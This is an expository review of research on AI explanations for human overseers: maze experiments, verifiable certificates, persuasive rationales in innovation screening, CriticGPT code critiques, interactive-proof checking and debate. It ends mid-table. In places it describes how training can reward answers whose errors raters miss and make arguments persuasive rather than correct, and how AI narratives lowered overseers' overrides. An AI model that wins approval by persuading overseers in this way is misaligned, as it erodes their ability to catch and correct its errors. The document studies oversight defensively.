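# AI explanations used to teach human overseers, compared with explanations that justify single decisions

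## Two uses of an explanation, and the ways it can be wrong

In AI research, an explanation is the set of reasons, highlights, examples or rules that an AI system gives, either with an answer or separately. Some authors call this a "rationale", and the field that builds and studies explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of the demand for explanations comes from human oversight, in which a person is responsible for judging an AI system's outputs and correcting or rejecting them. This overseer often has little time for each output and may know less about the subject than the system does. An explanation can help the overseer with the current output, and it can also help them get better at judging later ones. These two uses need different tests, and a partly wrong explanation may do more harm in one than in the other.

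Justification is the use of an explanation to help a person decide whether to accept one particular output. For example, an AI system reads a chest X-ray as pneumonia, marks a patch of the lower left lung in colour, and describes the cloudiness there as typical of infection. An emergency doctor weighs this explanation against the patient's cough and fever and decides whether to accept the reading. Instruction is the use of explanations to change what a person can do on later cases. The same explanations serve as instruction if the doctor reads several hundred of them over a winter and handles the next winter's patients differently because of them.

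Instruction can teach the task or how the model behaves. A doctor who has learned what early pneumonia looks like could diagnose it without the system. If she learns instead that the system reports pneumonia too often in patients with old lung scars, she knows when to check its reports more carefully, though she has learned nothing new about lungs. Either kind of knowledge helps an overseer, and a person can have one without the other.

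People asked to oversee an AI system seem drawn to both uses of explanations. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check how OpenAI's o4-mini language model had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many went through the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as working out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and then looking for points it had awarded unjustly. The analysis is qualitative, so it shows which approaches people prefer but not which catch more errors. The paper also draws on a theory that effective overseers need the power to intervene, control over their own actions, the right motives, and enough knowledge to recognise a risk, which the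 theory calls "epistemic access". Explanations mostly affect this knowledge.

Research has focused more on justification than on teaching. In *Tell me more, tell me more*, Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024) observe that people generally get explanations before they decide, but may learn mainly afterwards, when they have committed to an answer and can compare it with the system's. In their online experiment, 573 people matched Google Street View pictures to cities and then received the AI's answer as feedback. Some participants, chosen at random, also received an automatically generated explanation. Explanations improved learning among people who knew less at the start, and in the statistical model, how informative they found the feedback accounted for all of that gain. Task performance rose among the more knowledgeable participants too.

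The European Union's AI Act covers both uses without naming them. Article 4 concerns instruction. It originally required companies that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026 they need only support its development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Act requires more for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and *Article 26* requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 also covers justification, since overseers must be able to interpret an output correctly and override it in a particular situation. *Article 86* concerns only single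 decisions. It lets people whom a decision significantly and adversely affects, rather than overseers, demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) moved the start of Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 86*, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is unclear how far anyone can use the right before then.

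### Four kinds of flaw

A flawed explanation is false, incomplete or mismatched with its answer, whether or not the answer is right. The simplest case is a wrong answer with wrong reasons. For example, a system might report pneumonia in a healthy patient and place the coloured patch that marks its evidence over the shadow of the heart. A doctor who checks the patch has a fair chance of catching the mistake, because the patch's position is a clue that the diagnosis is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, cites an earlier experiment in which causal explanations helped people to recognise an unreliable AI when it was wrong.

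A right answer with wrong reasons is harder to notice, as when the patient does have pneumonia but the explanation points to the wrong lung. *AI Knows Best?* also reports that most participants in the earlier experiment did not start doubting a correct decision when its explanation was faulty, but tried to reconcile the two. Misleading images often persuaded them more than errors in text did, and they were more likely to question the decision when image and text conflicted. Reconciling the two may not harm today's patient, since the treatment could well be the same. However, the doctor may have changed her idea of what pneumonia looks like to fit the explanation. An experiment on recognising building styles measures that kind of after-effect.

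Reasons can also be true of the world but unfaithful to the model. Faithfulness, which some studies call correctness, is how closely an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output. Suppose the cloudiness is real and a textbook sign of infection, but the model responded to a mark in the corner of the image showing that staff used a portable X-ray machine. Hospitals use those machines for patients too ill to stand, so the mark was correlated with disease in the training data. The explanation is accurate about lungs but misleads the doctor about how the system works, so she has no warning that the system will report pneumonia when a patient with a broken hip and healthy lungs has an X-ray taken in bed.

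Finally, an explanation can be wrong in a looser sense, when its reasons are correct but the reader cannot use them. Examples would be a table of ten thousand pixel weights, or a radiologist's term that an emergency doctor never learned. An explanation that is useless to one reader can be excellent for another. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) draws on research into human learning to argue that explanations are more likely to teach when they fit what a person already knows.

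How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader takes the explanation to be evidence of. If the doctor wants to know whether the system reached its reading soundly, or what it will do with the next image, she needs evidence about the model, and an unfaithful explanation is useless or even harmful. If she wants to learn about pneumonia, the explanation has to be true of lungs, and she can learn a real sign of infection from it even if the system didn't use that sign. When an explanation is used to justify a decision, the need for faithfulness depends on the claim. A patch of the image that the doctor can inspect for herself supports the reading even if the model never used it, but a statement that the model gave little weight to the patient's age helps only if it is true.

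Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty suggest that explaining a system's algorithm may be unnecessary for learning, and that an account of its limitations, or the chance to probe it, could be enough. They argue for this position without an experiment of their own, and warn that models may rely on spurious correlations and that misleading regularities can hinder learning. In the portable machine example, a perfectly faithful explanation would point to the mark in the corner. This would teach an overseer what they need to know about the system, but it would be a bad medical rule, likely to fail in the next hospital. Current models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so an overseer may have only an after-the-fact explanation and no written steps to compare it with.

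### What the experiments measure

Two measures describe how a person performs while the AI is helping. Assisted accuracy is how often the person is right. Overreliance is accepting a wrong AI output, and researchers can express it as a share of all the wrong outputs. Suppose the doctor judges whether each of 100 X-rays shows pneumonia, and the system is right on 80 of them. She accepts 76 of the 80 correct readings and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. She is also right on the 8 wrong readings she rejects, so her assisted accuracy is 84 per cent, while her overreliance is 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent. If she had accepted every reading, her accuracy would have been 80 per cent and her overreliance 100 per cent. A small difference in accuracy can therefore accompany a large difference in overreliance. A better system produces fewer wrong outputs, so the same difference in overreliance has less effect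 on accuracy.

Her 84 per cent is also higher than the system's score alone. If it is higher than she would score alone too, researchers call the result complementary performance, or synergy. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely make this possible when an AI advises a person.

Error detection is the share of an output's errors that the overseer finds. For yes-or-no readings, it is the complement of overreliance, since the doctor who caught 8 of the 20 errors accepted the other 12. It becomes a separate measure when the output is long, such as a program with several bugs, because the overseer then has to find each error rather than just reject the whole output. It should be reported with the number of false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to every line would get a perfect score.

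None of these numbers shows whether anyone has learned. To measure learning, researchers test people after practice on new cases, without the AI. A good study includes a comparison group that practised without the AI, because people learn something from practice alone. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) has one set of hypotheses for learning and another for accuracy and overreliance.

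An unaided post-test shows whether a person has learned the task. Testing whether they understand the model requires forward simulation, in which they see a new case and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A doctor who assumes that the system reads X-rays as she does might do very well on the unaided test and badly at forward simulation.

### Whether lessons survive flaws better than single decisions do

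There is a good argument that instruction tolerates flawed explanations better than justification does. A doctor has to accept or reject a justification while the patient is waiting, whereas senior radiologists can vet a set of teaching cases beforehand and remove those where the patch is in the wrong place. Using many cases also helps. If each explanation has a one-in-ten chance of pointing to the wrong sign, and the errors are independent, the chance that most of a set of 15 are wrong is about one in 30,000. The learner can also try out the lesson, see how patients fare, and drop what does not work.

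Some evidence is consistent with the last step. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments on people who received advice from an AI. Synergy tended to be positive when explanations came with feedback and negative when they came without it. This is a correlation across studies, and the paper calls for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn. The result supports the idea that feedback lets people tell good advice from bad, but it does not show that feedback corrects a false lesson, because the analysis covered explanations in general rather than flawed ones. Tutoring systems that sometimes give wrong explanations offer a closer test.

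The opposing argument is that a misleading justification can spoil one decision, while a false lesson affects every later case it seems to fit, even after the hospital has switched the system off. If the doctor learns a false sign that appears in one X-ray in twenty, and she reads 2,000 a year, the lesson affects 100 patients a year. She may not look for a correction either. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty caution that simplified explanations can produce a sense of understanding instead of actual learning. An overseer who learns a mistake from the system will also tend to agree with the system when it repeats that mistake, and so lose the ability to catch it.

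Much of the disagreement depends on whether the flaws are scattered or systematic. The one-in-30,000 figure holds only if errors are independent. A model that responds to the portable machine does so every time, and if its explanations highlight the same irrelevant patch of lung each time, a doctor will learn the false sign more firmly from fifteen of them than from one. Averaging cannot remove this kind of error, but feedback can if it comes soon enough and the doctor connects it with the right cause. Vetting can also remove it if the person doing it knows the subject well enough to see that the sign is false, but such people are hardest to find where the system has learned things its overseers don't know.

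## Mazes: explanations that let a person check one answer

A flawed explanation can help with a single decision if the person can see the flaw and the flaw appears only when the answer is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses a task built to meet both conditions. In most earlier experiments, people accepted wrong AI answers at least as often with an explanation as without one. The team suspected that the choice of tasks partly explained this result.

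Each participant, an online worker in the United States, saw a maze with a marked start and four exits, only one of which led back to the start. An AI suggested an exit, and the participant then chose one. Easy mazes measured 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Having four exits makes overreliance easier to measure than a yes-or-no question would, because someone guessing at random agrees with a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time instead of half.

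The researchers simulated the AI's suggestions and made exactly 80 per cent of them right, because people in pilot studies had solved 83.5 per cent of the mazes alone. These rates were close enough that participants had little to gain by deferring to the AI. Participants first practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each maze whether they had been right. They got no feedback in the test that followed. Participants given easy or medium mazes did 30, six of them with wrong suggestions, and those given hard mazes did 15.

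Some participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the route from the start to the suggested exit on the maze. The route was open when the suggested exit was right and ran through a wall when it was wrong. Participants could therefore check the answer by following the line to see whether it crossed a wall, since any open route to the exit solves the maze. Other participants got the route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which was more tedious to check because they had to trace every step on the maze.

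So the wrong answers came with wrong explanations, and anyone who checked the explanation could spot the mistake. This did not depend on the explanation being faithful, because the simulated AI had no reasoning for the line to reflect.

### When people caught the wrong suggestions

The first study had 340 participants. Half saw suggestions with highlighted routes, and half saw suggestions alone. The second study added 170 people who got written directions. The table gives the estimated differences in overreliance. A positive number means people accepted more wrong suggestions in the condition named first.

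| Comparison | Mazes | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, against highlighted route | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| No explanation, against highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| No explanation, against highlighted route | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written directions, against highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written directions, against highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |

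These differences appear to be in log-odds. On that scale, 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were almost six times as high without the highlighted route. A person who would accept half of the wrong suggestions without the route would accept about 15 per cent with it. In an exploratory analysis, people on hard mazes also chose the right exit more often when they had the route.

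Highlighted routes made no clear difference on medium mazes, although the team had expected them to. The team expected no effect on easy mazes, but the interval there is wide enough to include a large effect in either direction. At every level of difficulty, written directions did no better than no explanation.

A small third study made the AI's mistakes easier to notice. On hard mazes, 16 people saw a highlighted line that stopped at the wall, and another 15 saw the line continue past the wall in blue. This second group accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Fifteen people with about three wrong suggestions each are weak evidence for a rate of zero, but the result suggests that people don't knowingly accept an AI's mistake when they lose nothing by rejecting it.

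Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the pattern as a choice about effort. A person can engage with the maze, by solving it or checking the suggested route, or can accept the suggestion, which takes no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation affects this choice only if it makes engaging noticeably easier. An easy maze takes little effort anyway. On a hard one, following a line is far less work than searching 2,500 squares, but decoding a long list of turns saves little effort.

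If people weigh effort this way, they should check more when a right answer is worth more. In a fourth study, each of 114 people did some hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. A fifth study measured how much people valued explanations. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between receiving 100 credits, worth at most ten cents, with the suggestion alone and receiving fewer credits with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller reward after each choice. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

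Mazes are an unusually favourable case. The team had earlier pre-registered two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early because the effect did not look large. They think even the harder version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy, since many participants skimmed for keywords. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to verify than the task takes to do by hand.

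The experiments also never showed participants a correct exit with a flawed route, such as a line through a wall. A participant who had learned during practice that a crossed wall means a wrong exit might well have rejected such a suggestion. The maze results therefore apply only to flaws that reliably accompany errors.

### Verification as the test of a justification

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation helps with a single decision only so far as it lets the person verify the answer, which fits the maze result. Fok and Weld compare this to a family of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. For example, it can take an enormous search to find a way to colour a large map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, but anyone who has the coloured map can check it border by border.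 Computer scientists call a solution that can be checked this way a certificate, and the highlighted route is a certificate for a maze.

With certificates, a person and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone. Suppose participants could check every route perfectly, accepted the AI's answers on the 80 per cent of mazes it got right, and solved the rest with their usual 83.5 per cent accuracy. They would be right on 80 per cent plus 83.5 per cent of the other 20, or 96.7 per cent in all. Fok and Weld give a more extreme example with 1,000 possible answers, in which a person who is right 80 per cent of the time gains two percentage points from an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time, provided the person can always tell when the AI is right.

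A certificate is equally good however the system arrived at it, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. They accept that faithful explanations may, over time, help people understand a system's abilities, which is a form of teaching.

Whether an explanation works as a certificate depends on the task as well as the format. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence stating this in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. If it labels a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the highlight does little to confirm the label, because the review may end by calling the film terrible. The coloured patch on the pneumonia doctor's X-ray has a similar weakness, since even a patch over real cloudiness does not prove that infection caused it.

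If a maze has several reachable exits and the task is to find the nearest, showing an open route to one exit does not let a person check the answer, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would not help a person and an AI together do better than either alone, but that showing the shortest route to every exit would. They do not test this, but it would be a good experiment, because the two explanations would look almost the same and differ only in whether they let a person check the answer.

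Verification also depends on what the person knows. A participant has to know that routes may not cross walls, and the doctor has to know where the lungs are and what infection looks like. An overseer who has learned more about the subject can verify more, so earlier instruction can make later justifications useful.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from experiments on AI-advised decisions. In 21, the explanations did not allow verification, and the team did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanations did allow verification, and the team outperformed both. In the remaining three, teams outperformed both without verifiable explanations, but they did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations do not seem to have caused the success. The evidence is less conclusive than the split suggests, because Fok and Weld decided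 which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public, and elsewhere in the paper they describe verifiability as a matter of degree.

### When explanations make wrong answers more convincing

Two of those three exceptions come from *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which Fok and Weld co-wrote. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. On the questions that the AI got wrong, people did worse than they would have without it.

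Vasconcelos and colleagues think the reviews were too easy for explanations to save any effort, and the arguments about the logic questions were too hard to follow. This interpretation is plausible but post hoc, and it explains only why people failed to check. To explain why they accepted more wrong answers than before, we also have to assume that an explanation can make people more confident in an answer without helping them test it.

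A newer experiment on LSAT questions had a better outcome. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared showing people an AI's answer alone with adding an explanation from a language model. The explanations raised agreement with correct AI answers from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent, the share of wrong AI answers that people corrected from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent, and total accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent. These figures imply that the AI was right on about 60 per cent of the questions, so people were more accurate than the AI when they saw explanations and less accurate than it when they saw only its answers.

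This does not fit well with a strict division between verifiable and unverifiable explanations, since Fok and Weld put LSAT arguments on the unverifiable side. A reader can check some steps of a logical argument without being able to produce the whole argument, and clear writing may make a gap easier to see. Explanations by human experts helped less, with 55.5 per cent accuracy, so the quality of the writing may matter too. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

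The LSAT result is not typical of model-written explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. People relied on the AI somewhat more when they had a narrative, but their accuracy barely changed at any level of persuasiveness. There were early signs that the most persuasive narratives did harm.

There is little evidence across tasks that explanations in general help people work with AI. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were largest on decisions, and teams did better at creating content. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Fok and Weld's argument predicts a weak average effect if most explanations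 are hard to verify, but the meta-analysis does not test this directly because it did not compare verifiable explanations with others.

The meta-analysis also found that teams tended to lose performance when the AI was better than the person and to gain it when the person was better. This complicates the use of overreliance as a measure. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time advised by an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. Accepting one of the AI's rare wrong answers counts as overreliance, even though deferring to it was the sensible policy. They would rather judge reliance by what the person could reasonably expect beforehand. But an overseer whose job is to catch those rare mistakes can't do so by deferring, even if deferring is sensible on average.

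### Innovation proposals and persuasive rejections

Many real decisions can't be checked as directly as a path through a maze can be checked against its walls. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied one such decision, the first screening of ideas for new ventures. In their study, 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals. One group worked without AI, another saw a language model's verdict on each proposal, and a third saw the verdict with a written rationale.

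Evaluators with AI help agreed with the model more often than those without it, especially when it recommended rejection. Persuasive narratives that were consistent across the judging criteria drove this agreement. Both groups with AI help screened better than the group without it, but the group that saw rationales did no better than the group that saw only verdicts. Lane and colleagues also saw signs that the narratives led people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

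Later accounts of the same experiment are less favourable to the narratives. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that verdicts improved decisions only when shown without narratives. The narratives led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. They also reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a person recognises a wrong verdict and goes against it.

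The effect is easy to miss if one looks only at how often people agreed with the model. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators in both AI groups agreed with the model about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people who never saw its verdicts. The narratives therefore changed which verdicts people followed more than how many they followed.

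A "wrong" verdict here is one that four experts disagreed with, and experts can misjudge a new venture too. This limits the experiment, but the task is still a good test of the verifiability argument because evaluators cannot look up whether an idea deserves to advance. They can only compare the rationale with their own impression, and a fluent case for rejection is easy to agree with when the proposal has little detail. For this kind of decision, a misleading rationale has much the same effect as a sound one because nothing in the text shows that it is misleading.

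### How much checking is enough

Some answers have no ready certificate but can still be made checkable piece by piece. A second model might criticise the answer or argue the opposite case, or the person might question the first model about details. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this questioning mathematically. It draws on interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a much more powerful prover. Here the verifier is a person with limited time who sometimes makes mistakes.

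The model makes a claim, and the person asks for details and checks them. The person accepts the claim once enough checks pass, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first. For each check, the analysis uses how often it can pass a false claim even when done properly, and how often the person does it wrongly. Given limits on these rates, Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever strategy the model uses. They also prove that the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the checks, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

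One of the checks they discuss is Freivalds' check. Suppose a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers, A and B, and gives the result as C. To check C without redoing the multiplication, the person draws a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies B by it, and multiplies A by the result. The person then compares this with C multiplied by the same column. The two always match if C is right, and match at most half the time if C is wrong.

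If the person also makes a mistake in 2 per cent of checks, independently each time, adding the two error rates gives an upper bound of 52 per cent on the chance that a wrong C passes one check. The chance that it passes five in a row is then at most 0.52⁵, or 3.8 per cent. A correct C passes all five if the person makes no mistakes, which has a probability of 0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent.

By these calculations, a person must make exactly five checks to guarantee accepting at most 5 per cent of wrong results and at least 90 per cent of correct ones. With four, up to 7.3 per cent of wrong results could pass. With six, the guaranteed acceptance rate for correct results falls to 88.6 per cent, because each extra check is another chance to reject one by mistake. If the person's error rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent, no number of checks guarantees both targets, so tired or inexperienced overseers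 can't make up for their mistakes just by checking more.

Breaking an answer into small checks does not help much if each check has little chance of exposing the error. Zhang and colleagues also describe an organiser who checks a conference schedule for clashes by picking requirements at random. If there are 40 requirements and the schedule breaks one, each random check has a one-in-40 chance of finding the clash. Even an organiser who makes no mistakes would need 119 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent, so going through all 40 requirements once would be easier.

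Both examples assume the person has something fixed to check against, such as the rules of arithmetic or a list of speakers and rooms. Merely asking the model to clarify its reasoning does not count as evidence in this framework, however reassuring the replies are. The error rate of real people is also an assumption. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on difficult exam questions, but used a second language model as the verifier. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

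## Code review and debate: help in finding the errors in one answer

A person who checks parts of a long answer at random will often miss its one error. A second model can help by writing what researchers call a critique, a statement that points to where the model expects an error. Like the highlighted route through a maze, a good critique gives the person something specific to verify, but it is a reason to reject the answer rather than accept it.

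Oversight researchers turned to critiques because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. If raters consistently miss a kind of error, training can reward answers that contain it but look good. Asking the model to justify its answers offers little protection, because training on the same ratings can make its arguments more persuasive without making its answers more correct.

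Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to find flaws in answers. They assumed that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it, as with a bug in a program. The models' main task was summarising one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary said that a story about a quiet king was set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique objected that it was set in a video game. Anyone can confirm this from the end of the story, which names the game.

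People who saw the model's critiques reported about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone. They also found 50 per cent more of the flaws that other people had deliberately hidden in misleading summaries. They took most of the flaws they reported directly from the critiques, so their main job was to decide which criticisms were sound. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault. But the measurements suggested that models can have relevant knowledge about an answer's flaws that does not appear in their critiques.

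### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 that comments on programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into those programs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the edited program, and were supposed to use only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

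The same contractors then ranked four critiques of the program, three by models and one based on their own description of the bug. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had found it. The team trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. The team suspects this was because raters often disagreed about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

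To write each critique, the final version of CriticGPT searched through 28 candidates and picked one based on its score plus a bonus for each issue it raised. A bigger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more bugs but raised more false or trivial objections.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed programs themselves. They took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80 per cent of the time on planted bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 per cent of the time. These bugs were easier for people to spot, and a person had already caught each one.

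CriticGPT also reported nonexistent and trivial bugs much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT did. McAleese and colleagues show the rates of caught and invented bugs only in charts, but they describe the rate of invented and trivial bugs as still quite high.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit them or add their own, but mostly just kept or deleted them. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's, though still more than critiques people wrote alone. Raters preferred them to unaided human critiques about 60 per cent of the time, much the same as for CriticGPT alone. The contractors therefore contributed mainly by removing false objections. They missed some, and OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024)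 acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after seeing an invented bug.

Better critiques may not lead to better verdicts, and the evidence on verdicts is weaker. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors checked the answer using the critique, and in 24 per cent of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they found such a problem in only 6 per cent. This comparison combines two effects, because CriticGPT both picked out suspect answers and explained what was wrong with them.

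McAleese and colleagues also tested contractors' verdicts against a known correct answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which passed all the problem's tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them choose correctly. The team thinks the critic missed the bugs because the team had sampled many solutions to find convincing wrong ones but used little computing power on each critique.

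CriticGPT is now mostly of historical interest. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe its successor at OpenAI and say CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. The newer reviewer can read a whole code base and run programs. In tests, this access let a model catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the new reviewer's comments. This is good evidence that they found the comments useful, though a programmer may also accept a harmless suggestion to avoid an argument.

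### What a false critique costs

CriticGPT reviewed a program that was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether a file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT objected that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer can test this by trying a path such as "/safedir2/passwords". If the critique had been false, the program would have refused the path, and the reviewer would have lost a minute. A false assurance that the program was secure would have given the reviewer no reason to try the path, and the bug would have stayed.

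This asymmetry is the main argument for using critiques that are sometimes wrong, but the argument depends on the reviewer being able to test them. In another sample, CriticGPT issued several warnings about a program that encrypts messages, and at least one described a bug that did not exist. A reviewer who knows little about encryption has no quick way to tell which warnings are false.

Suppose a reviewer has to accept or reject 100 programs, 20 of which contain a bug. A critic correctly reports the bug in 16 of those 20 (a hit rate of 80 per cent) and reports a non-existent bug in 20 of the 80 sound programs (a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent). If the reviewer can test each of the 36 critiques reliably in ten minutes, she spends six hours on them, including three hours and 20 minutes on false alarms. She then rejects the 16 programs with confirmed bugs and accepts the rest, so she is right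 about 96 of the 100.

If she can't test the critiques and believes them all, she also rejects 20 sound programs and is right about only 76. She would have been right about 80 if she had simply accepted every program. The critic is the same whether or not she can test the critiques, so the difference of 20 programs comes entirely from whether she can recognise a false one.

Either way, she accepts four programs with bugs because the critic raised no objection to them. If she would have found half of all the bugs by herself, she would probably have found two of these four. She still catches more bugs with the critic, 16 instead of ten, but only because the critic finds such a large share of them. Arguments in favour of each program could be worse than no help. If they persuaded her to dismiss five of the ten bugs she would have found by herself, she would accept 15 buggy programs.

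Trębacz and colleagues use a formula to decide whether a critique is worth showing to a programmer:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In the example, 16 of the 36 critiques are correct, or 44 per cent. Suppose that catching a bug saves two hours, checking a critique takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five minutes through distraction and lost trust. Each critique saves about 41 minutes on average. If only five of the 100 programs contained bugs, the same critic would produce about four correct critiques and 24 false ones, and the average saving would fall to about three minutes. To stay useful, a critic therefore has to become more precise as the code it reviews improves.

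OpenAI's newer reviewer catches a somewhat smaller share of bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. For automated checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer to catch more bugs and accept more false alarms, since those don't waste anyone's time. They also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A review that missed a bug would then falsely reassure them, even though the tool was built only to point out problems.

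### Debate as a source of reward

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question the model. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent would have had reason to point out.

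Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate could supply labels for training. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy condition had no critic, but the proposer always defended its own solution, so it was never forced to lie. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids. The researchers knew the correct result for each.

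The table shows how much the judge's score rose when a critic took part. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of only summarising what the others wrote.

| Proposer and judge | Task | Change in score, in points | Verdicts with own checking: consultancy, debate |
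|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

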